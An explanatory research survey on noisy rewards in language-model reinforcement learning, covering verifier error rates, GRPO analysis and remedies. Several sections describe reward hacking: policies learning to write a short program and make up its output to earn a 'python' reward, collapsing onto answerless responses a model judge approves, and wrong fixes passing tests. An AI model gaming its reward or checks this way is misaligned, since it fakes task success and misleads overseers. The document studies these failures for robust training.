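Separate error rates mattered most. Clean labels alone gave no clear advantage, since TrainRef, which used them, did about as well as SelectiveRM, which did not. Several other methods had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM, so it was not the best on every measure.

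The corrected loss beat the built-in error on all three datasets, although it can reward unlimited certainty about a single label. This is possibly because the reward models were small networks on top of an existing reward model, and the researchers stopped training when performance on separate data stopped improving. Both choices make it harder to memorise individual labels. A large model trained for longer might give the opposite result.

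CleanRM also produced a safer policy. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, 79% of a Qwen3-8B policy's responses to harmful requests on the HarmBench test were safe when it was trained with CleanRM, compared with 67% when it was trained with the ordinary reward model.

All the errors in these experiments were artificial, and the clean labels came from the same source as the test labels. With real raters, someone has to decide which labels count as clean. Pan and colleagues illustrate label noise with two replies to a user, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. In their example, the "true" preference is for practical help, so choosing reassurance counts as an error. If the raters who choose it simply want something different, CleanRM replaces their preference with that of whoever supplied the clean labels, rather than removing noise.

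## Answer checkers, tests and model judges as noisy rewards, from 2024

From 2024, developers partly replaced reward models with verifiers, programs that check results, for tasks such as mathematics and programming. Verifiers need no human raters and seemed to leave the policy nothing to exploit. The Tülu 3 training recipe gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular in 2025.

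The noise problem returned because verifiers make mistakes too. Many systems reduce the verifier's score to 0 or 1 to make it harder to exploit, as Cai, Wang and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). This binary reward fits the two-level noise model from 2018, with a false-positive rate (FPR), a false-negative rate (FNR) and J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

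### Measured error rates

The table gives error rates for five verifiers. The rates for the first two, measured on the competition problems in MATH-500, come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) measured the other three, which are reward models whose positive scores count as 1 and negative scores as 0. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and APPS contains programming problems.

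| Verifier | Task | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.1% | 0.24 |

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Their average false negative rate is 7% to 14% in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions, presumably because a right answer in science can take more forms. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Acceptance also depends heavily on the settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. False positives are rare, but one checker accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct value was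 10,000 or more.

Test suites often pass wrong programs. When researchers gave the HumanEval programming problems 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks, an automated attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

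Model judges err mostly by accepting responses they should reject. Some approve short, generic text that contains no answer, in the worst cases more than 90% of the time. AceMath-7B-RM looks like an exception, but El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by altering correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the model's 2% rate of accepting wrong answers could be an underestimate.

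Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of answers and may not hold during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### How GRPO uses the rewards

Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, between 4 and 16 in the experiments below, and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

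A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

This number, the advantage, plays the same role as the trainer's feedback in COACH. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right and the verifier makes no errors, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

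Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random verifier errors do to this comparison. An answer's average observed reward is FPR + J × true reward. If a share a of the answers is right, the group average is FPR + J × a. Subtracting one from the other gives

(FPR + J × true reward) − (FPR + J × a) = J × (true reward − a)

The FPR drops out because it adds the same amount to every answer's average reward. What remains is the error-free signal multiplied by J.

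Dividing by the standard deviation brings the error rates back in a weaker form. The average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where

σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = FPR + J × a

With a quarter of the answers right and no grading errors, the gap is 1/0.43 = 2.31. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.5, q is 0.425 and σ is 0.49, so the gap falls to 1.01. J alone would halve the gap, but noise shrinks it slightly more here because it also makes the rewards within a group more varied.

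### Learning, drift and collapse

To turn this gap into a prediction about training, Rad and colleagues first consider a policy that can give only one right answer and one wrong answer to a question. Let p be the probability of the wrong one. The policy stores it as log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), and a GRPO step changes z by an average of

−η × p(1 − p) × J/σ

where η is the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

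dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right apart from J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers die out and the policy learns.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change, only drift from the luck of the draw.
- If J is below 0, right answers die out and performance collapses.

The factor p(1 − p) also means that the policy learns fastest from questions it gets right about half the time. If it never gets a question right, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, however good the verifier is.

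Rad and colleagues conclude that, in this model, training with a noisy verifier reaches the same outcome as training with a perfect one as long as J is positive, but takes longer.

### False positives and false negatives in code training

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with a full set of tests and then altered the results at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight answers. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

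| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Performance changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected from the formula, since a J of +0.3 had raised performance by only two or three percentage points in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer answers. Answers over the length limit received 0 even if they were on track to be correct, which would lower J further.

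False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula's predictions for the end of training, but the formula predicts the opposite. Once almost every answer is right, the remaining errors should shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it makes some. Training should therefore finish faster with a verifier that makes only false positives.

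Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. When 12.8% of answers are correct and groups are very large, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the gap J/σ is 1.56 and 0.68 respectively. In groups of eight, the gap falls to about 0.75 and 0.60. It falls more with false negatives because the verifier accepts so few answers that often none in a group earns a reward. False negatives still do less harm, since the few answers that are rewarded are all correct.

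At J = 0.3, the comparison reverses once more than half of the answers are right. The extra harm from false positives may therefore be limited to hard problems, at least when the errors are random.

### Whether more training makes up for the noise

Every noisy run in the code experiments ended below the clean one, so they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim more directly by training two small Qwen models on GSM8K with added errors and varying the number of answers per question. The gap in accuracy remained even with much more computing power.

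A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, can make the loss permanent. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the accuracy at which GRPO settles when it applies such a penalty with strength β. For a single question, each round of training sets

odds of a right answer = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.3. With β = 1, accuracy settles at about 68% with a perfect verifier and 41% with the noisy one. With β = 0.1, both settle above 99.9%. So noise substantially lowers final accuracy only if the penalty is strong. Real training has a limited budget and must fit many questions with the same parameters, so the remaining gap on GSM8K may have other causes.

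### Flipped rewards: 72% instead of 76%

Studies of noisy verifiers seem to contradict one another. The most optimistic result comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, giving wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of the problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

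This fits the J model even though Lv and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves a J of 0.2. The policy has no information about which questions have reversed rewards, so training on the other 60% outweighs training on the reversed 40%.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on checking answers. In another run, the reward counted phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", and ignored the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the model started reasoning in circles until it ran out of space. Measured against that peak, checking answers added 5.6 points with clean rewards and only 1.8 with 40% of them reversed, so the noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit.

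Tolerance also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi, although J was still 0.4.

Another result in their survey suggests that reversing the rewards for all answers to a question is a mild form of noise for group-based methods. Reversing up to 15% of these groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered them by three to nearly five. If all the answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy still learns nothing from it. Reversing only one reward makes that answer look better than the others, even though all of them are wrong.

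### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They started from a dataset in which earlier researchers had replaced the answer key with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Eight of the first 20 answers they inspected were right. After checking the dataset with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, they removed 16.4% of it, which left 12,769 problems.

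The same model trained on this all-wrong key scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of benchmarks than when trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The damage from wrong labels depends a lot on the kind of error. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the policy can produce answers that match it. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it matched them easily and received 149% more reward than with the correct labels.

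J was negative because right answers never earned a reward and some wrong ones did, yet the model didn't collapse. This is probably because each label rewards a particular mistake on a particular question. Learning to give the wrong answer 17 on one problem doesn't teach the model to be wrong on another, while every rewarded answer also teaches it to finish its reasoning and use the right format.

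Arbitrary labels did more harm, with accuracy falling 7 to 28 points below the starting model's when Zhu and Kang used a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as the answer key. The policy rarely matches such a label, but GRPO may amplify these accidental matches, because a single rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.9 even if it was a lucky guess.

Human errors had a similar effect to the model's own. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data than on the corrected version.

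### One rewarded habit

Egashira and colleagues found the most extreme result by adding errors to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows two models' accuracy after training. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the problems.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
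| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

J doesn't account for the result in the last row. The verifier never rejects a right answer, so J is never negative, and it can be high at the start of training. Suppose 10% of answers contain "python" and 5% of those are right, while 22% of the other answers are right. The FPR is then 12% and J is 0.88. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1 and an answer without it gets 0.22 on average, so training makes the word, and whatever comes with it, more common.

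Models rewarded for using the word "python" wrote a short program and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. Rewarding "certainly" did less damage because the word tended to open ordinary worked solutions. Accuracy still stalled, because once every answer contains the word, every answer gets a reward of 1 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding 51 different three-word phrases, one per training run. For each phrase they measured how common it was before training, and the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

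| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Advantage with a perfect verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany good answers spread along with them, and progress stalls. A phrase that accompanies bad answers causes a collapse if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, the policy learns to solve the problems before the phrase can spread.

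How often the verifier gives the false reward also matters. When it accepted "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Solving the sums eventually earned about 0.9 per answer, compared with about 0.5 for the word alone. When the verifier accepted the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. Accepting wrong answers only when they were slightly too high, or only when they were slightly too low, produced fewer false positives than accepting both. But it harmed the models more, apparently because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

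### What reconciles the results

The three studies differ in how much reward a policy can gain by learning the verifier's error. When rewards are reversed on randomly chosen questions, no behaviour earns more than solving the problem, so the error slows learning without teaching the policy to do something else. With wrong answer keys, the policy can earn more by repeating its own mistakes, but it needs a different mistake for each question. When the verifier rewards a particular word, using that word earns full reward on every question, including questions the policy has never seen. The few corrupt states in Everitt and colleagues' theory were dangerous in the same way, because an agent that found one could stay there.

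Experiments with real verifiers fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that approved some responses that contained no solution. In 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems, the policy found such responses and its performance collapsed. Incomplete tests for a set of simple Python problems also accepted wrong programs, but these errors were tied to particular problems. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points, left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged and did not become more common over 800 steps.

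The harm from a faulty verifier also depends on the starting model. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, so the same verifier did no harm.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. This was surprising because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer has a J of 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations.

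Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, often to 20% either way. At that setting, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare words, so the policy shifts towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which happens to work well on these problems.

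Another group blames contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The last explanation is that strong models improve under almost any reward. Its supporters calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and report gains for models other than Qwen. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so the dispute is still open. The explanations are also compatible, since a model that remembers a problem probably tends strongly to solve it in a particular way.

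Shao and colleagues had also reported that training on a supposedly all-wrong answer key came within 5% of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang attribute this mainly to right answers they found in that key, but their own measurements suggest those answers played a smaller role. If performance falls evenly as the share of wrong labels rises, training on a key with 16.4% right answers should score only about 1.5 points higher than training on one with none, but the two studies' results differ by about four points.

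This makes MATH-500 a poor test of noise tolerance for Qwen models, because a method can look robust to bad rewards when the improvement didn't depend on the rewards.

### Remedies and the errors they address

Each of the main remedies has evidence for only some kinds of error:

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Random errors added to a perfect verifier | Higher accuracy at every noise level |
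| Noise-corrected GRPO | Errors of real reward models | Gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code |
| Forward correction | Right answers rejected because of their format | 31.2 with the correction, 20.4 without |
| Forward correction | The model's own wrong answers as the key | No consistent gain |
| Second verifier for rejected answers | Right answers rejected by a rule-based checker | Gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points |
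| Periodic trusted checks | One rewarded habit | Prevents stalling, and prevents collapse if frequent |

El Mansouri and colleagues start from the 2018 correction, (observed reward − FPR)/J. This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average cancels the FPR term and dividing by the standard deviation cancels J. They therefore change the division step. One version drops it, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. The other divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors, calculated by removing the variance that the errors add.

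In one test of ordinary GRPO with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.7% on GSM8K without the correction and 75.4% with it. Adding the new divisor raised this to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% of a perfect verifier. In tests of Dr. GRPO with real reward models, the researchers first measured each model's error rates on 20% of the dataset:

| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
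|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

These gains don't show that the method identifies wrong rewards. In the Dr. GRPO version, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, whether the reward behind it is right or wrong. For AceMath-7B-RM, that makes each advantage 1.7 times as large, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the advantages. Lowering the penalty directly might work as well. With light random noise, the corrected Llama policy beat one trained with a perfect verifier, by 71.0% to 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, helping the policy generalise. Changed training settings or chance could also explain the result.

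Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction is again the 2018 formula, which needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the FNR. One way to achieve this is to give each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.1, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7, and their averages are

right answers: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

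wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6

The gap, J, is 0.6, so the average update points in the right direction even if no one has measured the false positive rate. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. With real verifiers, their corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates and still found no consistent gain when half the answers in the key were the model's own mistakes. The correction also didn't help consistently with the human errors in BIRD. A single error rate can't describe a key that is always right on some questions and always wrong on others. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys.

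A second verifier can reduce false negatives directly. The TinyV system sends an answer to a small language model only if the rule-based checker has rejected it, which adds about 6% to the time per training step. Its developers did not report how many wrong answers the small model lets through, and that number decides whether the system helps. If the second verifier accepts a share s of the right answers it receives and a share w of the wrong ones, J changes by

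FNR × s − (1 − FPR) × w

where both error rates are those of the first checker. Suppose the model judge in the first table of error rates re-examines everything that the MATH-500 checker rejects, and its errors are unrelated to the checker's. J then falls from 0.90 to 0.65, because the judge rescues few right answers and accepts a third of the wrong ones. On science questions where the checker rejects half of the right answers, the same judge would raise J from 0.50 to 0.58. Even then, the policy might learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

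Fewer remedies target errors that a policy can exploit. One is to retrain the judge on the responses that fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. But a new search still found responses that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

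Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps was enough that runs whose accuracy would otherwise have stalled were only delayed. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, which gave the models no signal to learn from, so all further progress came from the steps that used the perfect verifier.
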